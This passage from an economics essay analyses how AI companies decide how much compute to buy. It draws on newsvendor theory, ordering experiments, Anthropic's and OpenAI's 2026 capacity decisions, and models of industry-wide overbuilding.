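| 1.76 GW (critical ratio) | 24% | 14% | $31.9 billion |
| 2.50 GW | 13% | 26% | $29.5 billion |

Building only for 10th-percentile demand would cost the firm more than half of its expected profit. Building so little would make sense only if revenue were about $13.3 million per megawatt, barely above cost. The solvency limit costs just $0.4 billion, because expected profit changes little near its peak. It reduces the chance that the firm can't cover the bill from 14% to 10%, which is worthwhile if bankruptcy would cost the firm's owners more than about $10 billion.

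For a very valuable company, even the 10th percentile may be too lax a test. If bankruptcy would destroy $100 billion, the firm maximizes the expected value of the business by ordering about 1.08 gigawatts. It would then run short of capacity 46% of the time and fail to cover its bill about 5% of the time. Outsiders who saw it repeatedly turn customers away might mistake this for timidity.

Higher margins widen the buffer. With no salvage value, the most a firm can safely order is its 10th-percentile demand multiplied by *p*/*c*. The firm earning $50 million per megawatt can order about 4.2 times its 10th-percentile demand, while the firm earning $16 million can order only 1.3 times. Amodei likewise said at the summit that the size of the buffer is "basically determined by my margins". In the example, once revenue passes about $73 million per megawatt, the solvency limit is higher than the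 best order and no longer constrains the firm.

In Amodei's trillion-dollar example on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic spends all of its expected revenue on compute, which leaves no buffer. He said that even $800 billion in revenue would then bankrupt the company. Because *p*/*c* equals one in this example, any shortfall would have the same result.

The limit can also explain why a firm would order an amount between its low and high demand forecasts, which the newsvendor rule alone would rarely produce. Under that rule, the firm that thinks demand is equally likely to be two gigawatts or six should order six if its critical ratio is above 0.5 and two if it is below 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer four. But a firm earning $25 million per megawatt, with a ratio of 0.52, would want six gigawatts and could pay for only about 4.2 if demand turned out to be two.

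Greater uncertainty pulls the two calculations apart, as the next table shows. Median demand is one gigawatt throughout.

| Standard deviation of log demand | Best order at $16 million per megawatt | Best order at $50 million per megawatt | Solvency limit at $50 million per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.76 GW | 1.33 GW | 2.50 GW |
| 0.8 | 0.58 GW | 1.76 GW | 1.49 GW |
| 1.2 | 0.45 GW | 2.33 GW | 0.90 GW |

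The profitable firm can ignore the solvency limit when demand is fairly predictable. When demand is very unpredictable, the firm has more to gain from a large order because the best outcomes are much better, but it can safely order much less. At a standard deviation of 1.2, it would want to order 2.33 gigawatts but could safely order only 0.90, which is less than median demand.

The limit of 1.49 gigawatts is too high in one respect, because it counts only the cost of inference. On the podcast, Amodei described a stylized firm that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference, and takes in $150 billion of revenue when demand matches its plan. If it paid only for inference, its revenue could fall by two-thirds before it could no longer cover its costs. With training included, its revenue can fall by only one-third. Using spare chips for research can raise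 the salvage value in the critical ratio, but it doesn't raise the solvency limit, because revenue from better models next year comes too late to pay this year's compute bill.

A firm with savings, however, can survive revenue below its compute bill. In the example, a reserve of $3.2 billion would let the firm order the full 1.76 gigawatts and still pay for it if demand came in at the 10th percentile. Anthropic's cash serves the same purpose on a larger scale. A firm can raise such a reserve by selling shares, which lets it build for high demand.

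### What people do when they know the odds

Outsiders rarely know what odds a firm faced when it placed an order. Experimenters get around this by telling people the odds.

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, asked 34 MBA students at Duke University to order an imaginary product called wodgets. Each wodget sold for 12 francs, and leftovers were worthless. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. Each student placed 15 orders at a cost of 3 francs per wodget and 15 at a cost of 9. The critical ratios were therefore 0.75 and 0.25, almost the same as those of the two AI firms above. The orders that maximized expected profit were 225 and 75, respectively. Before ordering, students could look up the range of profits for any order, and after each round they saw demand and their earnings.

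Participants in the original experiment ordered too little of the profitable product and too much of the unprofitable one. In *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, Davis and Flicker (2023) repeated the experiment with 40 students at each of two other universities and found the same pattern.

| Experiment | Average order when the best was 225 | Average order when the best was 75 |
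| --- | --- | --- |
| Duke (Schweitzer and Cachon) | 177 | 134 |
| Cornell (Davis and Flicker) | 196 | 131 |
| Texas at Dallas (Davis and Flicker) | 178 | 135 |

Average demand was 150, and all these orders lie between 150 and the best order, so researchers call the pattern the pull to center. It can't be explained by dislike of risk alone, which would make people order too little of both products, or by dislike of running out alone, which would make them order too much of both. Schweitzer and Cachon then ran a second experiment with 44 students who had studied the newsvendor problem the year before. Some faced demand between 901 and 1,200, so they could not lose money, and the pull to center remained. That left two explanations. The students may have started from average demand and adjusted too little, or they may have wanted to avoid ordering far from actual demand.

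The average order cut expected profit by 5% for the cheap, high-margin wodgets and by 61% for the expensive, low-margin ones. In the AI example, average demand is 1.38 gigawatts, higher than the median because a few outcomes are very large. Suppose managers started from that average and moved toward the best amount by the same fractions as the Duke students, 36% for the high-margin product and 21% for the low-margin one. The firm earning $50 million per megawatt would build about 1.51 gigawatts and lose only 1% of its expected profit. The firm earning $16 million per megawatt would build 1.21 gigawatts, twice the best amount, and turn an expected profit of $1.5 billion into an expected loss of $0.3 billion. If AI managers share this bias, the worst overbuilding should occur at firms with thin margins.

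The 1.51 gigawatts is almost the same as the 1.49 the solvency limit allows, so an outsider who knew this firm's forecast and saw its order couldn't tell whether the firm was biased or protecting itself from bankruptcy.

AI executives may not share this bias, but experience in buying offers little protection against it. *Managers and Students as Newsvendors* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann, 2012) found broadly the same pull in experienced procurement managers, who used information and training no better than students did. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) found the pull very stable across 24 papers. Whether it was stronger for profitable or unprofitable products depended on the experiment's design, so the 36% and 21% above are better treated as illustrations. *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* (Lau, Hasija and Bearden, 2014) found that the average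 pattern described many individuals' orders poorly, so it would be a weak basis for predicting what one chief executive will do.

People can learn to do better with enough practice. In the experiments in *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, repeated rapid feedback greatly reduced or removed the bias. Participants saw a new result every few seconds and went through hundreds of them, according to Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*. With slow feedback, one lucky result can make a bad strategy look good. A firm ordering data centers gets a result every year or two, under conditions that have changed since the last one, so its managers have less opportunity to learn than the participants did.

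Language models from a few years ago made similar mistakes. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) gave the wodget task to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, all long out of date by 2026. When the best order was 75, GPT-4 ordered 175 on average, a larger error than the Duke students made. With lognormal demand and a profitable product, it ordered 168, close to the best order of 165. But average demand was about 150 in that case too, so a model that biased its orders toward average demand would also have come close to the best order.

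### What the one-period model leaves out

Unlike an unsold newspaper, which is worthless the next day, a data center that is half empty this year can be full next year. *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) builds its model of AI services around this difference, since serving a customer does not use up a chip. If demand doubles every year, a firm with 1.76 gigawatts of capacity and one gigawatt of demand will fill the rest in about ten months. Growth therefore makes overbuilding cheaper than in the worked example, provided the chips don't become obsolete first. If growth stops, overbuilding is much more expensive than in the example, because the firm has committed to five years of payments and the example counts only one.

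A firm also learns from its sales and can order again. Zhou and colleagues model a firm that updates its forecast after each period, but when it sells out, it cannot see how much more it could have sold. Spare capacity can therefore improve the forecast, a benefit the critical ratio does not include. Being able to order more later is a reason to order less now, though keeping that option open can cost money.

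The rule also treats price and demand as beyond the firm's control. In practice a firm can cut its prices when it has idle chips and raise them when it has too few, which makes a wrong order less costly. Rivals' orders make it more costly if they add so much capacity that prices fall for everyone, since the firm then earns less than *p* even on the machines it fills.

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the firm knows the odds. The Duke students knew them exactly. A clothing company can estimate them from years of similar products, but an AI firm has only a few years of sales, during which its products have changed completely. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.8 but firms believe it is 0.4. The firm earning $50 million per megawatt will order 1.33 gigawatts instead of 1.76, and it will run short 36% of the time instead of the 24% it expects. The firm earning $16 million will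 order too much, 0.76 gigawatts instead of 0.58. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, well above the $50 billion at the top of Amodei's range. One miss doesn't prove that the range was too narrow, but a firm that orders compute every year or two has few chances to check its ranges against results.

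## What happens to an AI firm that ordered too much or too little?

An AI firm usually can't return its chips when demand is lower than expected, and it can't get many more at short notice when demand is high. But it can quickly move them between serving customers and doing research, which makes ordering too much or too little less costly. Moving chips this way also makes the accounts misleading, because a firm that ordered too little can report a bigger profit than one that ordered the right amount.

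### Amodei's model of profit

Amodei described to Dwarkesh Patel an imaginary company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half of that compute to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, and the other half for research, including training new models. Its profit is $50 billion.

Each dollar of compute used for customers brings in $3, so earning revenue of *R* uses *R*/3 of compute, and the rest goes to research. The compute bill is $100 billion regardless of revenue, so profit is *R* minus $100 billion. The last column of the table shows what the company would have earned if it had forecast demand correctly and bought equal amounts of compute for customers and research.

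| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Profit | Profit with a perfect forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion | $70 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | Zero | $33 billion |
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | Loss of $40 billion | $20 billion |

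Amodei concluded that AI companies make profits when they have underestimated demand and losses when they have overestimated it. This is slightly too strong, because a perfect forecast in his model also produces a profit, equal to a third of revenue. A profit well above that level indicates a compute shortage, though investors who looked only at that year's profit would attribute it to good management. With revenue of $210 billion, for example, the company earns $40 billion more than it would have with a perfect forecast, because it has $40 billion less research compute than it wanted.

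### What spare compute is worth to researchers

When revenue is only $60 billion, the company has $80 billion of compute for research, four times what it would have chosen with a perfect forecast. The extra compute has some value, but probably much less than it cost.

Amodei assumes that research has logarithmic returns, so each doubling of compute yields roughly the same improvement. When Patel suggested that a lab might want to spend more than half its compute on research, Amodei replied that going from 50% to 70% would only make the model about 1.4 times as large. He thought the $20 billion for that increase might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

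Suppose returns to research are logarithmic and the last dollar of the planned $20 billion of research was worth what it cost. If research spending rises to $80 billion, the last dollar is worth 25 cents, and the extra $60 billion is worth 20 × ln 4, or about $28 billion. Research therefore recovers a little under half the cost of the mistake. The same calculation applies to a shortage. A company with $30 billion of research compute instead of $70 billion saves $40 billion but gives up research worth 70 × ln(70/30), or about $59 billion. It is about $19 billion worse off than with a perfect forecast, even though its profit is $40 billion higher.

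Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a different curve, in which the speed of research rises with the square root of its compute. Quadrupling the compute would then double the speed, and cutting research from $70 billion to $30 billion would slow it by about a third. Nobody outside the labs can say which curve is more accurate, but on either one the surplus is worth less per dollar than the research the company had planned.

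The spare chips also have to suit the work. In its prospectus, which Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but also warns that it could be left with unsuitable leased infrastructure if its needs change. A large training run needs many chips in one place with fast connections between them, so spare inference chips scattered over several sites are more useful for small experiments. Anthropic can probably move work around more easily than most firms because, according to Forlini, it spent years building software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies.

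Extra research is most valuable when a firm has lost customers because a rival's model is better. OpenAI may have been in this position in the autumn of 2026, after the weak launch of GPT-6.2. But if demand is low because large companies take years to adopt AI, a better model will face the same delays.

One way to judge whether surplus compute is useful for research is to ask whether the firm would have paid full price for it had it known how low sales would be. Amodei's answer about the $20 billion suggests that he would not have. A firm's claim that its surplus is useful is more credible if it wrote down its plans for spare chips in advance than if it decided it needed more research after sales fell short.

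### How Anthropic responded to its shortage

Anthropic had too little compute in early 2026, when its growth far exceeded the tenfold increase it had planned for. It first rationed use by tightening limits on Claude Code and lowering them further at peak hours for individual subscribers. Such rationing loses little revenue at first, because people on a flat monthly fee pay the same however much they use.

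Claude Code's performance also got worse that spring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in late April Anthropic attributed the decline to three bugs that had affected the product since March 4. The company had not caught them in internal tests and could not reproduce the problem when users first complained. If that explanation is right, customers who left over quality did not leave because of the chip shortage.

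Anthropic also placed large orders. In early April it signed a deal with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts. Within a month it agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years in return for up to five more. Because of lead times, little of that capacity could help customers who were hitting their limits in April.

In early May, Anthropic got quick relief by renting all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX had acquired in February, built the Memphis data center. The deal was to provide 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, while Anthropic still had ten gigawatts on order. Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its paid Claude Code plans, ended the peak-hour reductions and raised the limits for software developers who pay by use.

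In Amodei's model, a shortage shifts compute from research to customers, because the split between them "gets determined by demand", as he told Patel. Anthropic's accounts suggest that management has more control over the split than that. Gan calculates that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 was not for serving paying customers. The lab is probably Anthropic, since Gan uses its prospectus. If so, moving another tenth of its total compute to customers would have increased the amount serving them by more than a third.

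Anthropic may have had good reasons not to do this. Some of the 73% probably went to free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and higher limits for flat-fee subscribers would have brought in little money right away. A lab that cuts its research too far will also lose customers to better models later. Still, at least part of the shortage customers experienced came from how Anthropic chose to divide its compute.

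### Profit and loss during a shortage

Anthropic's second quarter fits Amodei's model well. The company had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but Amodei said in February that it could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. It then projected its first operating profit, $559 million for the second quarter, according to Augment. That quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Anthropic had also warned that later quarters might not be profitable, because payments for more compute were coming due.

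In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million even though it was still short of compute. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that compute costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%, so Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute bought at high prices, along with $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

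Amodei's model can't produce this result because its compute bill is fixed. Suppose the company with $210 billion of revenue buys enough extra compute to bring research back up to $70 billion. At the normal price, this costs $40 billion and profit falls from $110 billion to $70 billion. If emergency compute costs twice as much, profit falls to $30 billion. Profit in a shortage therefore depends heavily on whether the firm accepts the shortage or pays to end it.

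Paying double for research compute would be a bad deal in this example, since the firm would spend $80 billion to recover research worth $59 billion. But the firm should pay double if it would otherwise turn customers away, because each dollar's worth of compute at normal prices brings in $3 of revenue. A firm in a shortage should therefore be willing to pay a much higher premium for compute to serve customers than for compute to do research.

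Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's total loss for the first half of 2026, about $80 billion, came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, and that cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The loss therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic ordered too much or too little capacity.

### Renting from a rival

SpaceX's prospectus lists the price of the first agreement as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That price covers capacity at two groups of data centers, not just Colossus 1.

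The difference affects estimates of what Anthropic paid. Rent of $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, would be $50 million per megawatt if it covered 300 megawatts. That is about four times the typical cost and equal to Anthropic's highest reported revenue per megawatt. An analyst told Fortune in May that they expected SpaceX to earn only $3–4 billion a year from the deal, or $10–13 million per megawatt, which is an ordinary price. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, since Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute.

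Further deals up to October raised the full rent to about $3.1 billion a month. In the third quarter, one customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or just over $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic. That amount almost exactly matches Anthropic's spending on short-term compute in the same quarter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that SpaceX then reported its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business.

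Anthropic now depends on a competitor for much of its spare computing capacity. If SpaceX gives its 90 days' notice as soon as it can, Anthropic will lose the capacity under the first agreement by early April 2027. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with its own leased data centers, but nearly all of the $213.8 billion of commitments that might fall through is due after September 2027. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. That equals one or two months of the full rent and is far less than it would cost Anthropic to have no replacement capacity.

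Quiroz-Gutierrez does not explain why SpaceX had a whole data center to spare. xAI may have built more than its Grok models needed. It was able to hand over the entire site within a month, which suggests that it could do without it. Or it may have moved its work to newer machines, since it began building a larger site, Colossus 2, in 2025. But the first agreement also covered a second group of data centers, so SpaceX was renting out more than one old site.

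SpaceX may also have decided that renting out compute was a better business than using it. It was preparing to go public and wanted more sources of revenue. It then kept signing larger deals for months, which a company with only a one-time surplus would have had little reason or ability to do.

All three explanations imply that the compute was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. In that loose sense, SpaceX had a surplus that went to a rival with a shortage. But SpaceX appears to be renting out its capacity at a profit, so the evidence doesn't show that it overbuilt. If Anthropic had forecast its demand better in 2024 and 2025, SpaceX might have had much more trouble finding a tenant.

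### OpenAI's changing target

People have worried more that OpenAI ordered too much. The company had said it was committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on AI infrastructure "in the coming years". In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The second figure is less than half the first, but the two cover different periods and may cover different things, so OpenAI may not have cut its plans by that much.

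Altman had said in November 2025 that the $1.4 trillion would be spread over about eight years, which would run to 2033, while the $600 billion covers spending only through 2030. If spending started in 2026 and rose by 23% a year, a firm spending $1.4 trillion by the end of 2033 would have spent about $600 billion of it by the end of 2030. The different end dates could therefore explain the whole gap. The larger figure was also a total of announced infrastructure commitments, while the smaller one was a spending plan for compute. OpenAI may have dropped or delayed some projects, but we can't tell how much from the difference between the two figures.

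The target has since gone back up. In July, OpenAI raised its projection to $750 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A private presentation from the same month put the figure at about $856 billion, 43% more than in February, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so it may include more than the February figure did. OpenAI's forecast of its 2030 revenue rose by less, from more than $280 billion to $350 billion.

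Signed contracts may cover only part of these totals. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, estimates that OpenAI's disclosed agreements imply about $614 billion of spending by 2030, assuming every project stays on schedule (reported in 杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). If he is right, OpenAI could still change its plans for roughly $136 billion of the $750 billion without breaking a disclosed contract. Moerdler expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, so any total that stops in 2030 leaves out the most expensive year.

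OpenAI's cash losses have also been hard to forecast. Stan reports that the company expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, less than the $305 billion it had projected in May, even though its compute plans grew. Partners are financing much of the construction, so not all of its cost appears in OpenAI's cash flow. But The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than an earlier projection.

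In Amodei's model, a loss means that a firm has overestimated demand, and OpenAI did miss several of its revenue targets in 2026. Yet a source cited in 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* said the company still felt "very short" of compute in September. OpenAI could have overestimated demand from paying customers and still felt short of compute, because researchers can nearly always use more chips. An outsider can't tell whether it was turning paying customers away without knowing how it divides its chips between customers and research, and OpenAI has not published a prospectus like Anthropic's.

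## Why do competing firms overbuild at the same time?

Several AI firms could each misjudge demand badly without leaving the industry with too much capacity. If one firm ordered too much and another too little, the second could rent the first's spare machines, much as Anthropic rents from SpaceX. The industry ends up with a surplus only when many firms overestimate demand at the same time.

Suppose five equal-sized firms each typically order 40% too much or too little. If their errors are unrelated, high orders offset low ones, and the typical error in the total is only about 18%. If any two firms' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error in the total is 31%. With twenty such firms it is still 29%, so adding firms reduces the error little when they share a source of error. In general, for *n* firms with typical error *σ* and correlation *ρ*, the typical error in the total is *σ*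 × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*).

AI firms share many sources of forecast error because they follow the same research results, buy from the same few suppliers and read each other's announcements. But shared errors can just as easily make forecasts too low, as they did for most of the forecasters Todd scored. Economists have proposed several mechanisms to explain why firms would overbuild at the same time. Competition neglect is a mistake in the firms' reasoning. The others (preemption, learning by overshooting and business stealing) can lead to overbuilding even when every firm reasons correctly.

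### Ignoring what rivals are building

High prices attract new capacity, which then brings prices down. Competition neglect means expecting rivals to add less capacity than they will.

Forecasts of a shortage can lead competing firms to overbuild at the same time. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for data center capacity in 2028 will be 86 gigawatts and supply 68, a gap of 18. Suppose five firms read that forecast and each orders enough to fill the part of the gap it expects the others to leave. If they predict each other correctly, each adds 3.6 gigawatts and the gap closes. If each expects its rivals to add only half of what they actually add, each adds 6 gigawatts, for a total of 30, which is 12 too many. Even if each expects 80% of what its rivals add, they overshoot by 3.4 gigawatts.

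The best evidence for competition neglect comes from shipping. Dry bulk ships carry cargo such as coal and grain, and a new one takes two to four years to arrive, about as long as a data center takes to build. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) found that when ships were earning a lot, owners paid more for used ships and the industry ordered more new ones, but owners' later returns were low.

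Buyers underestimated how fast earnings would fall, so they paid too much for used ships to earn a normal return. Greenwood and Hanson therefore fitted a model in which shipowners expect a jump in demand to last longer than it does and partly overlook how much their competitors will build in response. They estimated that even fairly small mistakes like these are enough to cause very large swings in prices and investment.

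Small mistakes can greatly change what buyers will pay for a ship because its price depends on many years of earnings. Suppose a ship is earning more than usual and 80% of the extra carries over from each year to the next. At a 10% discount rate, the extra is worth about 3.7 times its current annual amount. A buyer who thinks 90% carries over will value it at 5.5 times that amount, or 50% more. Mistakes may not explain all of the low returns, since investors may knowingly accept less when money is plentiful.

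AI executives think about rivals' capacity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025 that the industry would overbuild, and said he looked forward to leasing cheap capacity in 2027 and 2028. Sam Altman told reporters that August that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. But an executive can expect an industry-wide glut and still underestimate how much rivals will build when placing a particular order. The five firms above, for example, overshoot even though they expect rivals to fill two-thirds of the gap.

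Amodei told Patel that some other AI companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were placing huge orders because the orders sounded cool. He was talking about competitors and named none of them, so his remark is weak evidence. When he explained how Anthropic sizes its own orders, he started with its revenue and asked how fast it would grow. That method accounts for rivals only if the growth forecast includes the loss of customers and pricing power to rivals' new capacity.

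### Building before a rival does

Steven Grenadier, a finance professor at Stanford, showed in 1996 how fear of a rival can cause a building boom even while demand is falling. In his model, two landlords each own an old building and can replace it with a better one. Both have the same accurate beliefs about how demand may change. Construction takes time and is irreversible. When one landlord opens a new building, the other's old building earns less rent.

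A landlord with no rival would wait until demand was well above the break-even level, to avoid building just before a slump. Two landlords can also wait while demand is strong, because each knows that the other would respond to a new building at once. Starting first would gain little, and both collect rent from their old buildings while they wait. If demand weakens enough that a second builder would hold off, the first to build would have the only modern building for some time. Neither landlord wants to be left with the old one, so both start immediately. If construction takes years, the new space may open after demand has fallen further.

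AI firms have similar reasons to move first, because sites with power are scarce. When Anthropic took over OnePWR's generator orders, its competitors could no longer get those generators. New restrictions in some states also give developers elsewhere a reason to start building before they are sure of a tenant, if they fear their own state will do the same. MacCarthy reports that Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centers and that Pennsylvania and Oregon have imposed limits.

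Chips are less suited to preemption than sites are. A grid connection obtained in 2026 will still be useful in 2032, but a chip bought in 2026 will be several generations old by then. Anthropic's policy of securing data centers early and ordering chips later is a sensible response to this difference. If other firms do the same, preemption should produce a surplus of sites and power before a surplus of chips.

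Spending has kept rising despite worries about a glut. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies and their peers would spend more than $700 billion that year. By October, MacCarthy put the figure at roughly $750 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone. OpenAI raised its 2030 compute plans in July, even though it had missed several monthly revenue targets earlier in the year. Fear of falling behind competitors could explain the increase, but OpenAI had also raised its forecast of 2030 revenue, so it may simply have expected more customers.

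Amodei has resisted the argument for matching a rival's orders. He asked Patel whether a company would gain much more by spending $1 trillion a year on compute than by spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there was "some gain" but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Unlike Grenadier's landlords, an AI firm can let a reckless rival fail, provided it can survive long enough with less capacity.

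### Finding the edge of a new market

Firms often do not know how big a new market is until they have built more than it will absorb, because a firm that sells out cannot see how much more it could have sold. The economists Rafael Rob (1991) and Joseph Zeira (1999) modeled this problem. In both models, firms expand as long as the market absorbs what they add, and a crash follows when capacity exceeds demand.

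Barbarino and Jovanovic (2007), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, used a model of this type to explain why optimism often rises just before a crash. Rising optimism can be reasonable if most new markets stay small and a few become enormous. A market that has already grown large is then probably one of the few, so the chance that it stops growing at the next unit of capacity falls as it expands, a pattern statisticians call a decreasing hazard. They fitted the model to the telecom sector from 1971 to 2001, a period that ends in a crash.

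Suppose that half of the markets that can fill any given amount of capacity could also fill twice as much. Once the industry has filled 10 gigawatts, there is a 9% chance that demand won't fill one more. At 100 gigawatts, that chance is only 1%. But an industry that keeps doubling its capacity takes a 50% risk of overbuilding at every doubling, and the possible surplus grows. If demand falls short, an expansion from 10 gigawatts to 20 leaves an average of about 6 idle, while one from 100 to 200 leaves about 61 idle.

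A rational firm will accept a 50% chance that its new machines sit idle if machines in use earn more than twice what they cost, as Anthropic's did at their peak. High profits in a boom therefore do not show that the market is safe, because firms would not have taken the risk without the prospect of such profits.

The pace of AI building fits this account. MacCarthy cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that data center capacity will double in 2027. Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and might build about 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At that pace, if demand stopped growing for a year, the industry could have more idle capacity than its total capacity a few years earlier.

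MacCarthy argues that the present shortage is temporary and that a glut will follow, as happened with railroads and internet networks. In Rob's and Zeira's models, capacity sells out until the crash, so today's shortage is weak evidence against his prediction. But we can't infer from the earlier gluts how much capacity AI customers will eventually use. The potential AI market also grows as better models and lower prices create new uses, so an overshoot may not last.

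This mechanism explains why crashes follow sensible investment, but it doesn't imply that firms build too much on average. A firm that builds more than customers will buy loses money finding the limit of demand, and its rivals learn that limit for free. Each firm therefore has a reason to let another build first, so total building could be too slow.

### Students in a simulated market

In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) tested whether people avoid crashes after seeing the same sort of market several times, as they should if crashes happened only because nobody knew the size of the market. The participants were 122 students at MIT's Sloan School of Management, most of whom had several years of business experience.

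Each student ran a company launching a new product and set its price and target capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. Capacity took four quarters on average to reach the target. Word of mouth made sales grow quickly at first, but then the market ran out of new customers and sales fell to the level needed to replace worn-out products. Students could lose any amount without going bankrupt.

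The only competitor was a computer program with simple rules. It projected the recent growth in its orders four quarters ahead, ordered capacity to match and set its price at a fixed margin over cost. A student who understood how the market worked should have been able to beat it.

Paich and Sterman created five versions of the market that differed in the strength of word of mouth and in product life. Strong word of mouth made demand rise faster and turn down more suddenly, and a long product life made the fall deeper. Nearly all the students played all five versions, in different orders, with time to think between games.

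Students earned much less than they could have, and fell furthest short in the markets with the strongest boom and bust. They improved with practice, but these harder markets lowered their results just as much in later games. Paich and Sterman concluded that students had become familiar with the game without learning what caused the bust.

*Boom and Bust Behavior*, a follow-up study by Gary, Dosi and Lovallo, suggests how this mistake happens. In a modified version of the game, players earned about half of a benchmark profit. They based their capacity targets mainly on their earlier expectations of demand and largely ignored how fast demand was growing. Because new capacity arrived late, they had far too little in the boom and too much once the market was saturated. Players who understood the market more accurately earned more and had milder busts.

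Industry experience may not be enough to prevent this. Gary and colleagues also report an experiment in which veteran managers from commercial property and oil tankers each played a game about their own industry and still made short-sighted decisions that led to booms and busts.

The CT scanner market of the 1970s is a real example. EMI, the British company that invented the scanner, had 16 competitors by 1976, and hospitals were waiting 9 to 12 months for delivery. Manufacturers expanded quickly, but the market was already close to saturation, which they could have estimated by counting hospitals. Sales fell by nearly half in 1978, and EMI's medical electronics division went from a $29.1 million profit in 1977 to a $28.7 million loss in 1978.

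Unlike EMI's customers, AI firms' customers pay for continued use. A hospital that has bought a scanner won't buy another for years, but a company that uses Claude every day pays every month. Even if AI firms ran out of new customers, their revenue would level off instead of collapsing. The number of hospitals limited demand for scanners, but no similar count limits demand for AI. The simulated bust is therefore a better guide to sales of AI chips, which customers buy once and then replace, than to sales of AI services.

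### Taking customers from rivals

A firm can profit by entering a market even if most of its sales are taken from competitors. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that this business stealing can lead more firms to enter than is best for firms and customers combined.

Suppose that each firm pays $10 billion to enter a market, that all of them sell the same product, and that serving another customer costs nothing extra. Demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and a firm alone in the market would earn $160 billion before its entry cost. If three firms share the market and each chooses its output taking the others' as given (economists call this Cournot competition), each earns $40 billion before entry costs. A fourth firm would earn $25.6 billion, or $15.6 billion after its entry cost, so it enters. Lower prices make customers $24.8 billion better off, but the first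 three firms together lose $43.2 billion. The fourth firm's entry therefore leaves firms and customers together $2.8 billion worse off. Firms would keep entering until there were seven.

Amodei also used Cournot competition to explain to Patel why AI firms should eventually make money. He expects three or perhaps four companies to survive, as in cloud computing, because a newcomer would have to invest something like $100 billion and its arrival would push everyone's margins down. If Amodei is right, business stealing will not bring in many extra firms. But he also expected the survivors to "compete to push their research budgets up", which could lead to the same waste. A lab that trains a slightly better model may win customers from a rival, which then has to train a better model too.

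Mankiw and Whinston found that the result can reverse when products differ, because a new firm may offer something customers value more than they pay for it. Amodei thinks AI models differ more than cloud services do, even in the kinds of code they write well. But these differences may not last. Security researchers found that China's Zhipu AI can now match American models at finding security bugs, though not at other tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune.

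So far, new demand has probably mattered much more than customers taken from rivals. According to MacCarthy, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) that Google processed rose from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. Consumer spending on AI more than tripled in a year, to $40 billion. Firms could not have grown that much just by taking each other's customers. Anthropic's slow third quarter may be an early sign that this is changing, if OpenAI's Astra model did draw away some of Anthropic's customers.

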